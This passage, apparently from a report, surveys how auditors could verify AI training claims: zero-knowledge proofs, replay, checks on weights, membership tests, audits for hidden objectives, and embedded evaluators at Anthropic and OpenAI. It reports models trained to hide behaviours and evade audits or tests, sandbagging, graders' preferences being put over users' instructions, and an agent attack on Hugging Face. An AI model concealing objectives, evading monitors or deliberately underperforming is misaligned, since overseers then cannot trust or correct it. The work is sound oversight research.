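None of the tested systems comes close to handling the largest training runs. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) argue that this could change within about three years, though they have not built the system they propose. The developer would publish hashes of its intermediate results during training, while a device controlled by the auditor would record hashes of the traffic between machines. When the auditor challenged a step, the developer would re-run it and prove in zero knowledge that randomly chosen numbers were correct. If 1% of the numbers in the step were wrong,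 checking 4,605 would almost certainly reveal an error.

For a model with 405 billion parameters, the researchers estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training. An earlier estimate in the report by Baker and colleagues was that zero-knowledge proofs would multiply the cost by about 500,000. Most of the saving comes from checking samples instead of proving every calculation. The proposal still depends on solving 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass, the part of training that calculates how to change the parameters, for a model with at least a million parameters. The researchers say nobody has done this. They presumably mean in the arithmetic that chips use, because their paper also describes earlier proofs of the backward pass in simplified arithmetic.

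The proposal covers only pretraining, for the simplest kind of large model. It leaves reinforcement learning for later, although most oversight methods apply there.

### What reinforcement learning adds

When a model trains on a fixed dataset, the data and the program determine each update. In reinforcement learning, the model writes much of the data itself and a grader supplies the rewards. A system such as Liu and Sharma's could treat the finished episodes and their rewards as the data and confirm that the model learned from them as declared, but it wouldn't show how the rewards were produced. If a team skipped a debate and entered a reward of 1, the update would still replay correctly. The checker therefore also has to repeat the model's writing and the grader's judging.

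Small rounding differences matter more when the model is generating text. It chooses each token partly at random, so a tiny change in the probabilities can change which token it picks. The rest of the text and the reward may then be completely different. A checker can feed the recorded text to the right checkpoint and see whether the model assigns each token roughly the recorded probability, instead of expecting an identical transcript.

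The developer could also make its software produce exactly the same results when rerun. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report an overhead of 1.6% to 8.2% for training a 7-billion-parameter model on eight chips. But for one common way of dividing a larger model among chips, the available settings for repeatability would reduce communication speed by 64% to 89%.

Large training runs often use separate groups of machines to generate episodes and to update the model. The machines generating episodes may still be using an older version of the model when the next update begins, so one batch can contain episodes from several versions. A checker who used the wrong version would find discrepancies even in an honest run. The developer therefore has to record which version generated each episode and keep enough checkpoints to recreate that version.

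Tools cause similar problems, because a model that searches the web during training may get different results from one day to the next. The checker can replay the episode using saved results, but has to trust that the search engine returned them, unless the search company signed them at the time.

A checker can re-run an AI judge, and the developer can in principle prove the judge's verdicts with proofs of inference, which show that a particular model produced a particular output from a given input. *VRMaaS* (2026) applies verifiable scoring to reward models. The obstacle is again the computation required. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite a system that needs up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a single machine would take about 285 years to prove one pass by the judge for each of 10 million debates, but about three days to prove 300 randomly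 chosen verdicts.

A verifier can't re-run a human judge. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) prove that, in general, a developer also can't prove that secret material passed a check by a person or a laboratory, even if the verifier has plenty of time. Their example is a company that claims its secret molecule passes a series of laboratory tests. A sceptical partner could ask the laboratory to repeat the tests, but would have to submit the molecule. In the mathematical version, the test results are random, so the partner can't predict them without asking about that particular molecule. They also show that debate doesn't avoid the problem.

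This mainly rules out a general method for convincing the public about human feedback while keeping that feedback secret. Some checks involving human judgment may still be possible to prove privately, and the result doesn't affect an auditor whom the developer allows to read the transcripts.

Chiesa and colleagues suggest getting around the problem by having the judges sign their answers. Suppose an annotator's software signs her verdict together with the question, responses and critique shown on her screen. The developer could then prove that its rewards came from signed verdicts without publishing any of them. But the public would have to trust whoever held the signing key to sign only genuine verdicts. If the developer ran the labelling software, it could sign verdicts that no annotator had given. Even a genuine signature wouldn't prove that the annotator had read the critique.

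### The program and the claimed method

A successful proof establishes that the declared program ran on the declared data, but someone still has to judge whether that program is the method the developer claims to have used. For example, a debate training program would pass every replay even if the debate's result had only a thousandth of the weight in the reward, or if the judge never saw the second debater's arguments.

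Replay would also miss honest mistakes. The reward code that had access to Mythos Preview's chain of thought was part of the training program, so re-running the program would have produced the same rewards and confirmed that training had run as declared. Replay is better at detecting fraud, such as presenting the records of a compliant run as the history of a model trained another way.

Whether replay catches corner-cutting depends on when the developer must declare its training program. If it must declare one program for the whole run, a replay that includes the judging could show that the team dropped the debates in the final two weeks. But developers often have good reasons to change a run, as Reflection did with Beam. If the developer can declare a new version at any time, a version without debates will replay perfectly, though anyone who compares the versions will be able to see the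 change and its date.

The declared data poses the same problem, because a proof that a model learned from certain demonstrations doesn't show how the model that wrote them was trained.

Keeping the training program secret makes it harder to judge. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that zero-knowledge proofs of training generally don't hide the training procedure, because the public needs it to check the proof. An outsider checking an oversight claim needs to see that procedure, though developers may regard disclosing it as a drawback. Liu and Sharma's system lets the developer keep the program private and publish only its hash. The proposal by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues does much the same with the description of the training step. The public could then confirm that the same secret program ran throughout, but not whether it involved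 debate.

An auditor could read the program in confidence and publish the hash of the version it approved. Anyone could then check that the proof referred to that version. The audit would be a lot of work, because the program might include grading code for more than a hundred environments and scoring guides in ordinary language. Zarov and colleagues found that code review alone can miss faults, so the auditor would also need to run the graders on real episodes and read the inputs they received.

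## What the finished model reveals about how it was trained

When a developer has deleted its training records or may have falsified them, an auditor can still use the model itself as evidence. Once the developer has released the model's weights, other people hold copies that it can't alter, unlike logs on its own computers.

An auditor might try to infer that some training took place after a known starting point, that the developer used a particular type of algorithm, or that a particular oversight method supplied the feedback. Each is harder to establish than the one before.

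### Comparing a model with its own reruns

Training the same model twice with the same data and settings but different random numbers gives two slightly different models. An auditor therefore needs to know how large such differences normally are before treating one as evidence. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, measured this normal variation in Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model.

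The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, such as one that responds to numbers and markup. They ran 500 passages of general text through the model and recorded which pairs of features, one from an earlier layer and one from a later layer, were active together. The 10,000 strongest of these links made up the model's graph. To compare two models, they took all the links in either graph and calculated the share that appeared in only one.

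The researchers then trained the model to call software functions. Some runs used fine-tuning on demonstrations, some used reinforcement learning, and others used direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. The researchers also repeated the fine-tuning on Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters.

| Training | Distance from the starting model | Distance between reruns | Runs further from the start than any two reruns were from each other |
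|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, 1.7B model | 0.057–0.062 | 0.034–0.038 | 5 of 5 |
| Fine-tuning, 8B model | 0.044–0.045 | 0.022–0.026 | 4 of 4 |
| Preference optimisation, 12 steps | 0.032–0.034 | 0.030–0.033 | 3 of 4 |
| Preference optimisation, 29 steps | 0.032–0.036 | 0.030–0.033 | 1 of 4 |
| Preference optimisation, 60 steps | 0.032–0.037 | 0.029–0.033 | 3 of 4 |
| Reinforcement learning, 100–300 steps | 0.034–0.039 | 0.035–0.039 | 0 of 5 |

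In the smaller model, fine-tuning replaced about 290 to 320 of the 10,000 links. Two reruns differed by about 175 to 195 links, so an auditor who had only one fine-tuned model could easily read too much into the details of its graph. But fine-tuning clearly left a trace in both models.

Preference optimisation left a trace at the edge of the normal variation, and the trace did not grow with more training when the researchers rebuilt every graph on the same type of chip. It had seemed to grow in the original graphs, where none of the four runs stood out at 12 steps, two did at 29, and all four did at 60. Building a graph on a different type of chip can change it about as much as rerunning the training does.

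Reinforcement learning did not stand out from its reruns at all, even though the model had become better at its task. It may still leave a trace, because the runs were short, the graphs came from general text instead of the task, and the comparison can miss a change that all the runs share.

Chen and colleagues found a similar order in Tulu 3, a public pipeline that released a version of Llama-3.1-8B after each stage of training. Fine-tuning moved the graph by 0.33 and preference optimisation by 0.20. Two alternative reinforcement learning runs then moved it by 0.04 and 0.09, but the resulting models were 0.10 apart, which is more than either run had moved the graph. There is only one model from each earlier stage, so nobody can tell how much of those larger movements a rerun would have reproduced.

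### What reruns can prove, and what they cost

The number of reruns limits how confident an auditor can be, however large the difference is. Suppose training changed the graph no more than a rerun would. The starting model is then statistically just one more run, so with k trained models the auditor has k + 1 interchangeable ones. At most one of them can be the odd one out, meaning that it is further from every other model than any of the others are from each other. Each has the same chance of being that one, so the probability that the starting model is the odd one out by luck is:

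p ≤ 1/(k + 1)

With four runs, the limit is 20%. Reaching the usual 5% threshold takes at least 19 runs, all of which must stand out. Chen and colleagues later fine-tuned the small model 20 times, and all 20 runs stood out, which lowers the limit to 1/21, or 4.8%.

The reasoning treats the starting model as interchangeable with the trained models, though they all descend from it. The researchers acknowledge this limitation, and for fine-tuning they rely more on the size of the effect and its appearance in a second model. The limitation matters most for borderline cases such as preference optimisation.

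Nineteen runs are practical when each has 29 steps and trains a small adapter. Beam's main reinforcement learning run took four weeks. If the released model counted as one of the 19, an auditor would need 72 weeks on the same machines to do the other 18. The auditor would also need the original data, graders and settings, which are the records that are missing or in doubt. Using an approximate recipe would introduce other differences, which the auditor couldn't tell apart from signs that the developer had lied.

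The auditor also needs the starting model, which many developers never release. Without it, a property the model already had can look like a result of training. In Qwen's graph, the top 1% of features received 42.7% of the total link weight. The starting model had the same concentration, but someone who examined only the version trained with reinforcement learning might have attributed it to that training.

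A developer could also supply the wrong starting model. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (2026) describes a test that compares a model with a declared original to check whether somebody has removed its tendency to refuse harmful requests. In two cases, the researchers declared an already stripped model as the original, and the test failed both times. They conclude that the original needs a hash signed by its publisher. For a claim about oversight, the publisher is usually the developer under suspicion, so the developer would have to commit to the starting model before the training in question began.

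### Telling one algorithm from another

Comparing two types of training takes fewer runs. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, all four fine-tuned models were further from the start after 29 steps than all four models trained with preference optimisation. Only two of the 70 ways to divide eight models into two groups of four separate the groups completely, so if the type of training made no difference, the probability of such a result would be at most 2/70, or about 3%.

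However, the fine-tuning also used a learning rate ten times as high, which makes each update larger. The experiment therefore distinguishes two particular recipes but doesn't show that the algorithm made the difference. If an auditor found only a small change, it could have come from preference optimisation or from fine-tuning with a lower learning rate.

Changes in particular internal states might give a more specific trace of the training method. In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) mapped the states in which a model repeats itself or flatters the user, using 23 models from four families, and then followed these states through controlled training. Fine-tuning on demonstrations tended to move and reshape the region these states occupy. Training on rewards mostly left the region in place but changed how often the model entered it, or how strongly it affected the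 output. This fits the larger movement Chen and colleagues saw after fine-tuning, though using it as a check also requires the model's weights from before and after training.

Most released models, like Beam, have been through several kinds of training. An auditor with only the first and last versions would see their combined effect, and the larger changes from fine-tuning could hide the smaller ones from reinforcement learning.

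A model's performance is a poor guide to which algorithm trained it. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared 20 variants of direct preference optimisation under identical conditions and found none that reliably improved on the standard version. It also found that the ranking of algorithms changed with the size of the model, so the algorithm that best explains a high score may depend on that size.

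### Whether the developer used particular data

If a developer claims to have trained a model on a set of critique-assisted labels and the auditor has a copy, the auditor can use a membership test, which estimates whether a given text was in the training data. Researchers usually report the test's accuracy as an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen text from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

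Most of these tests use likelihood. If the model assigns a text unusually high probability, that text may have been in its training data. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models* that this signal weakens in reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own attempts instead of teaching it to copy a supplied text. Successful attempts do become more likely, but an outsider usually has only the task and not the text of those attempts.

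Tao and colleagues look for narrow habits in how a model solves problems. They ask the model to solve a problem, show it its own solution, and ask for a different one. They then compare how uncertain the model was at each token of the two solutions. If the patterns are very similar, the model may have learned one route to the answer during training. On models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, this method improved the AUC by up to 30%, while older methods performed close to chance.

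Some of the developer's training problems may leave no such habit, because every attempt at them earned the same reward. *WildTrace* (2026), a set of tests built on a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, includes a reinforcement learning prompt as training data only if attempts at it earned different rewards.

The results of membership tests also depend heavily on the texts chosen for comparison. If the training texts are older than the others, a test can do well just by separating old text from new. *OLMO-DETECT* (2026), by Shi, Xiang and colleagues, removes this kind of clue by matching training texts with outside texts on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality. It uses OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data is public. As a check, the researchers trained a classifier on only the words of each text, without querying the model, and it did no better than guessing.

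They then ran 18 tests on models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The best average AUC, 0.68, came from one of the simplest tests, which adjusts the text's likelihood for how well the text compresses. Tao and colleagues' method averaged 0.47 on preference and reinforcement learning data. Tao and colleagues had used different tasks. For two kinds of logic puzzle, they compared existing training puzzles with newly generated ones, which may have made detection easier.

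The type of data mattered more than the stage of training. The better tests averaged 0.90 on one set of school mathematics problems used in reinforcement learning, but 0.50 on the preference data, so they would not help check the developer's set of labels.

An AUC of 0.68 is low for judging a single text. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a test that wrongly flags 5% of texts from outside the training data will catch about 16% of training texts. An auditor could do much better by testing a whole dataset. If the auditor compared 100 texts from the dataset with 100 from outside, the expected gap between the average scores would be nearly five standard errors.

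But averaging doesn't remove a bias in the choice of texts. When Shi and colleagues stopped matching the two groups, one test's AUC on mathematical web pages rose by 0.29 and another's fell by 0.31. They could match the groups well because they had OLMo 2's entire training corpus, which an auditor of a closed model wouldn't have.

Even a perfect membership test could show only that a preference pair was in the training data, not whether the annotator saw a critique before choosing.

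### Whether the model learned from another model

A model may have learned from an older one whose reasoning the developer had graded. An auditor would check for this by looking for signs of distillation from the older model.

The auditor may know which questions the developer used but not the teacher's answers. In *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2025) use the student's answers instead. They found that a distilled model is more often almost certain of its next token when it answers a question from its training data. Their score measures how far the probabilities of the first few hundred tokens fall short of near-certainty. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the AUC was 0.918, and the test caught 47% of the training questions while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. Both groups of questions came from the same dataset, so differences in date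 or subject are unlikely to explain the result.

This test identifies the questions, but the auditor also wants to know who answered them. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (Yin, Morris and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that comes closer to showing this. The method gives a copy of the model the opening of a candidate text and uses reinforcement learning to reward it for reproducing the rest. Texts that the model saw in training become easier to reproduce than texts it didn't see.

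In one experiment, the candidates were reasoning transcripts from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had learned from only one of the two. The AUC reached 0.984 when the teacher was DeepSeek-R1. This score may partly reflect DeepSeek's style rather than particular transcripts, but the test would still help an auditor identify the teacher.

The same method distinguished competition mathematics problems used in fine-tuning from other problems with an AUC of 0.859. That figure is harder to interpret because the training problems dated from 2021 to 2024 and the others from 2025.

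An auditor with the new model's weights and some of the old model's transcripts might use such a test to catch an honest mistake, such as an engineer reusing an old dataset without knowing its history. The test would be harder to apply to successive models from one company, which probably write much more alike than DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini do. The new model may also have learned from the old one's answers but not its reasoning, in which case the test would need a different set of candidates.

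### Searching for a hidden objective

In a blind auditing exercise, a format Marks and colleagues introduced in 2025, one team trains a model to pursue a hidden objective and another team tries to discover it. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that a team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. Because the successful team had both the weights and the data, the comparison doesn't show which mattered more.

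A later experiment suggests that auditors can need the training data to find a hidden behaviour. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters to encourage extreme acts that favoured a particular politician, but only with users who already held extreme views. Auditors who queried the models without knowing the politician's name found nothing, even when they knew what triggered the behaviour. A language model that read samples of the training data picked out the harmful examples, though less precisely when they were rare. An auditor who has lost access to the records would probably have lost this data too.

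*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) made such exercises repeatable. It includes 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, made with different training methods. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, and was trained not to confess it. An AI agent audited each version 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each audit, and the audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

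With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a second model write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. Tools that examined the target's internal activity did worse than the best tool, and one reduced the success rate to 22.3%.

Success depended strongly on how the model had learned the behaviour. The best tool found the behaviour in 83% to 87% of attempts when the model had learned it from documents describing it. The tool helped less when the model had learned from demonstrations, and hardly at all when the researchers had also used the stronger of two methods to train the model not to confess. A real auditor wouldn't know which of these rates to expect.

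*Introspection Adapters* (2026) reports better results on the same benchmark with an adapter that trains a model to describe behaviours it has learned. To build one, researchers need many models whose behaviours they already know. *WaXup* (2026) used 520 for its tests on models with 14 billion parameters, and found that the standard version quickly memorised them. Building an adapter that reports oversight methods might first require training hundreds of models under known methods.

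All these teams were looking for a behaviour or objective. If they find that a model flatters users, they learn something important about the model but little about its graders, because annotators may reward flattery whether or not they see a critique.

### From an algorithm to an oversight method

The evidence that some training occurred is good for fine-tuning in models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, but weak for light reinforcement learning. Evidence about the type of algorithm also comes mostly from small models and from training recipes that differed in more than the algorithm. None of these studies tried to identify the oversight method that supplied the feedback.

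If debate is used only to score a model's answers, it affects the model only through the rewards. If an ordinary grader would have given each answer the same reward as the debate did, training with either would produce the same model, and testing the model could not reveal which was used. Nominal use of debate, where the debates hardly change the rewards, is therefore almost impossible to detect from the finished model. If debate did change the rewards, the models would differ, but a stricter scoring guide or a more capable grader might have changed the rewards in a similar way.

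Some methods might leave a more specific trace. Kenton and colleagues trained the same model to solve problems and to criticise solutions, so an auditor could test whether a model supposedly trained this way is unusually good at criticism. But the developer could also have taught it that skill by fine-tuning it on debate transcripts, without using a judge's verdict as a reward.

It is no easier to confirm that a developer followed a ban on chain-of-thought grading, because a model can keep a good monitorability score even after graders have seen its reasoning, as GPT-5.4 Thinking did.

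Researchers could test whether this kind of inference is possible by training eight copies of one model on the same tasks, four with debate and four with an ordinary grader, and asking a separate team to sort them. The team would have a 1 in 70 chance of sorting them correctly by guessing. The rules should also penalise false accusations, as they did in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), where a team looking for models that deliberately underperformed could win only by identifying all of them without accusing any honest model. Even if the team sorted the eight models correctly, the result would apply only to that training recipe and model size, and Beam is about 60 times as large as the biggest model in which Chen and colleagues detected fine-tuning.

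A test that works on honest developers may also fail against one that knows how the test works. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained specifically to evade the paper's test. Both of the test's measurements looked normal for this model, although it gave unsafe answers to all 20 harmful requests it received. Six ordinary fine-tuning runs did not evade the test, even when they made the model less inclined to refuse. A similar test for an oversight method, if anyone built one, might therefore catch errors and corner-cutting but miss deliberate fraud.

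## How much access auditors need and what they now get

An auditor working inside the company can read what the graders received, ask engineers why they changed the settings, and compare the list of episodes with the job records, so the auditor doesn't have to infer the oversight method from the finished model. How much the auditor can establish depends on what the developer lets them see, and outsiders benefit only if the auditor may publish the result.

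### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Each level includes all the access auditors have at the previous level, plus more.

| Level | Typical access | Duration | Can detect | Cannot detect | Rough cost | Expected readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Queries to several versions of a model, written statements, a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed training; any intentional concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Now |
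| 2. Moderate | Samples of training logs, some training data, compute allocation records, staff interviews | Months | Negligence; departures from policy in the areas examined; cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3. High | All models' internals, training data, detailed logs and compute accounting with cryptographic provenance, internal messages about safety | Several years | Most concealment and corner-cutting; major undisclosed training runs | Compromised monitoring equipment; collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
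| 4. Very high | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure, hardware checks, short-notice inspections | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden jobs | Entirely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in cryptography | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The costs are very uncertain. The dates are forecasts made in January 2026, and those for levels 3 and 4 assumed that significant investment would begin soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for developers of advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

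The level a claim needs depends largely on whether the audit must catch fraud or only error. At level 1, the auditor takes the company's statements mostly at face value, including any about training. A level 2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence but still assumes that the sampled areas are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone, so the lower two levels are less likely to catch fraud. The logs, compute accounting and proofs of training described earlier become part of the audit only at level 3. Even then, Brundage and colleagues think that when the stakes were very high, someone who expected the company to exploit every opportunity to cheat wouldn't rely on the result.

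### What each level could establish about a claim

A level 2 audit should be enough to check the bare claim "we used debate". Its samples of training logs would probably include some debates, and the auditor could check that the verdicts were used to compute the rewards. At level 1, the auditor would have only the company's word for it, because they can't tell from querying the finished model whether it was trained with debate or another kind of grading.

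A claim to have used debate in 60% of episodes, or on every task of a certain type, is harder to check. A level 2 auditor could estimate the percentage from a sample, but the estimate is reliable only if the sample comes from a complete list of logs. If the developer chose the logs, it could have left out a two-week stretch without debates. With full access at level 3, the auditor could count the tasks and the debates, and compute accounting could reveal whether a large part of the run was missing from the logs.

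Checking the claim "We never graded the chain of thought" requires the most access. A level 2 auditor would very probably have found the error that affected 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes if the sampled logs included the graders' inputs, but would probably have missed Anthropic's smaller error, which affected fewer than one episode in 10,000. With complete logs, the auditor could scan every grader's input, which is the only practical way to find such a rare fault.

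Level 3 is still not enough if the claim also covers the models that supplied training data. Brundage and colleagues say a level 3 auditor might conclude, for example, that the company had no undisclosed runs above an agreed threshold. But writing the million demonstrations in the earlier compute example took only 450 chip-hours, which would fall below almost any practical threshold. Ruling out a hidden job of that size would require level 4, which doesn't yet exist.

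Broad access also doesn't help an auditor who doesn't examine the graders. An auditor could spend months inside a company studying its defences against hackers and learn nothing about how it trained its models. The audit report therefore has to state which claim the auditor checked, as well as the level of access.

### METR's access at Anthropic

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested models shortly before release. Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests couldn't have caught incidents like the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants evaluators to have the same access as employees.

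Anthropic has gone furthest in giving outside auditors access. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". According to Reuters, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks.

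Auditors still cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture (the design of the network), though Clubic reports that Anthropic generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. Withholding the architecture matters little for inspecting graders, because an auditor can read what a grader received without knowing the model's design. It would matter for replaying training steps, which requires running the model. Excluding customer data could be a bigger problem if some episodes contain users' conversations or some preference labels come from users' feedback.

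METR may publish its findings on risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. The company can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the withheld information.

Anthropic's other evaluators get less access. Reuters describes three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing a chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in this tier. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge. METR is in the highest tier, with employee-like access and similar publication rights.

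METR's arrangement looks like level 2 on the scale that Brundage and colleagues propose, with some features of level 3. METR has wide access and its funding doesn't come from Anthropic, but it can't examine everything, and Anthropic hasn't announced any cryptographic records of training.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI chose a different arrangement in November 2026, giving four organisations narrower jobs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) both quote OpenAI as saying that assessors' access may include checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff, depending on what each assessment needs.

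| Assessor | What it examines | Training information | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected checkpoints, relevant data and code, reinforcement learning results with available reasoning and rewards, records of training interventions | Two reports, from which OpenAI may have confidential material redacted |
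| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Samples of checkpoints, episodes and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential material |
| Goodfire | Problems that appear in models' internal activity during training | Access to model internals | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests after post-training | Information about those tests | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential material |

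METR's assessment is probably the most useful example to follow when checking an oversight claim. METR can sample episodes from the run and set its own priorities within the agreed access. If those episodes include the graders' inputs, METR could apply the sampling methods described earlier, although OpenAI has asked it to look for misbehaviour by the model, not mistakes in the grading. The access covers only one run, so a clean result would not apply to the older models that supplied that run's training data.

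Apollo will examine four claims, including that training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers' controls and that reasoning about subversion would be detectable. Chain-of-thought grading matters to both claims, because a grader that penalises such reasoning might teach the model to hide it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says Apollo will receive the available reasoning, rewards and relevant code. These may not show whether a grader saw the reasoning. If OpenAI also lets Apollo run the graders, Apollo could change the reasoning in some episodes and see whether the rewards change.

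OpenAI may withhold information if providing it would be technically infeasible, create security risks or expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo's access also covers only the agreed claims, particular models and set periods.

Access to employees is more restricted. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest candidates. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved approaches the assessors, the assessors must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

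Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team dropped the debates for the last two weeks of a run. Apollo could look for the gap in the logs and report what it finds. If the logs are missing and OpenAI refuses to confirm her account, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions, but it can't publish what she said.

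### What assessors have been able to publish

Publication terms varied in METR's earlier work. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, with the raw chain of thought, and a wide range of non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided what non-public information METR could disclose. For its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the unredacted version and gave its opinion of the redactions, including whether it agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons for them.

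OpenAI's terms were stricter when METR and Redwood Research tested its system for monitoring AI agents in July and August 2026. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each organisation sent one researcher, OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the devices they used never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary. METR and Redwood Research could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, though they expected more transparency in future.

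On 5 November, three weeks after Anthropic announced the new arrangement, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a high-access assessment of how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the details were confidential and could help its competitors move faster. For this assessment, it could redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it had described in October.

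METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact evidence, and whether METR's findings depended on what was redacted. It also listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can therefore see where the public argument is incomplete, but they have to trust METR's judgment of the redacted evidence. Trusting that judgment is harder when the evidence is ambiguous, and METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

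Neither the study of OpenAI's monitoring nor the study of Anthropic's research checked the companies' oversight methods. Apollo's planned report on training incentives may come closer. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier joint work in which OpenAI's models increasingly put graders' preferences ahead of users' instructions as reinforcement learning went on. Outsiders could make this finding about the effects of training without confirming what the graders saw. The new pilot will last four months, and Apollo hasn't said when it will start.

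Even if an assessor did check an oversight claim, the company could redact much of the result. It might let the assessor publish "the ban was followed" but not the number of episodes, the kinds of task or the graders' prompts. Readers then could not judge whether the sample was large enough. A useful compromise would be to publish how the assessor drew the sample and the highest violation rate consistent with the results, which would reveal little about how to build a model.

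### Objections to the new arrangements

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told the US broadcaster NPR that only two of OpenAI's evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none has access to Slack, the company's internal messaging system. She thinks conversations with employees help outsiders find what they have overlooked. Old Slack messages could be especially valuable for checking an oversight claim, because engineers may have discussed a broken grader there without recording it anywhere else. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had dismissed, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning.

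OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and its choice of partners but agrees that it falls short of Altman's promise.

The companies also choose their evaluators, and sometimes pay them. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture, a consulting firm, to evaluate its models, while acknowledging that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for such work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). That averages at least $200 million a year from each, compared with the several million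 dollars that Brundage and colleagues estimate for a level 3 audit, so cost is probably not the main obstacle to deeper auditing. But an evaluator that earns so much from one client may hesitate to endanger the relationship, and experiments in other industries support this concern.

METR doesn't have this particular conflict because it accepts no funding from AI companies and relies on individual donors, philanthropic organisations and public institutions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. In August, METR reported that it had secured commitments of around $71 million in six months. It still needs companies to give it access, however, and a company that disliked its findings could choose another auditor next time. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors,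 and at level 3 they would require someone other than the company to fund the audit.

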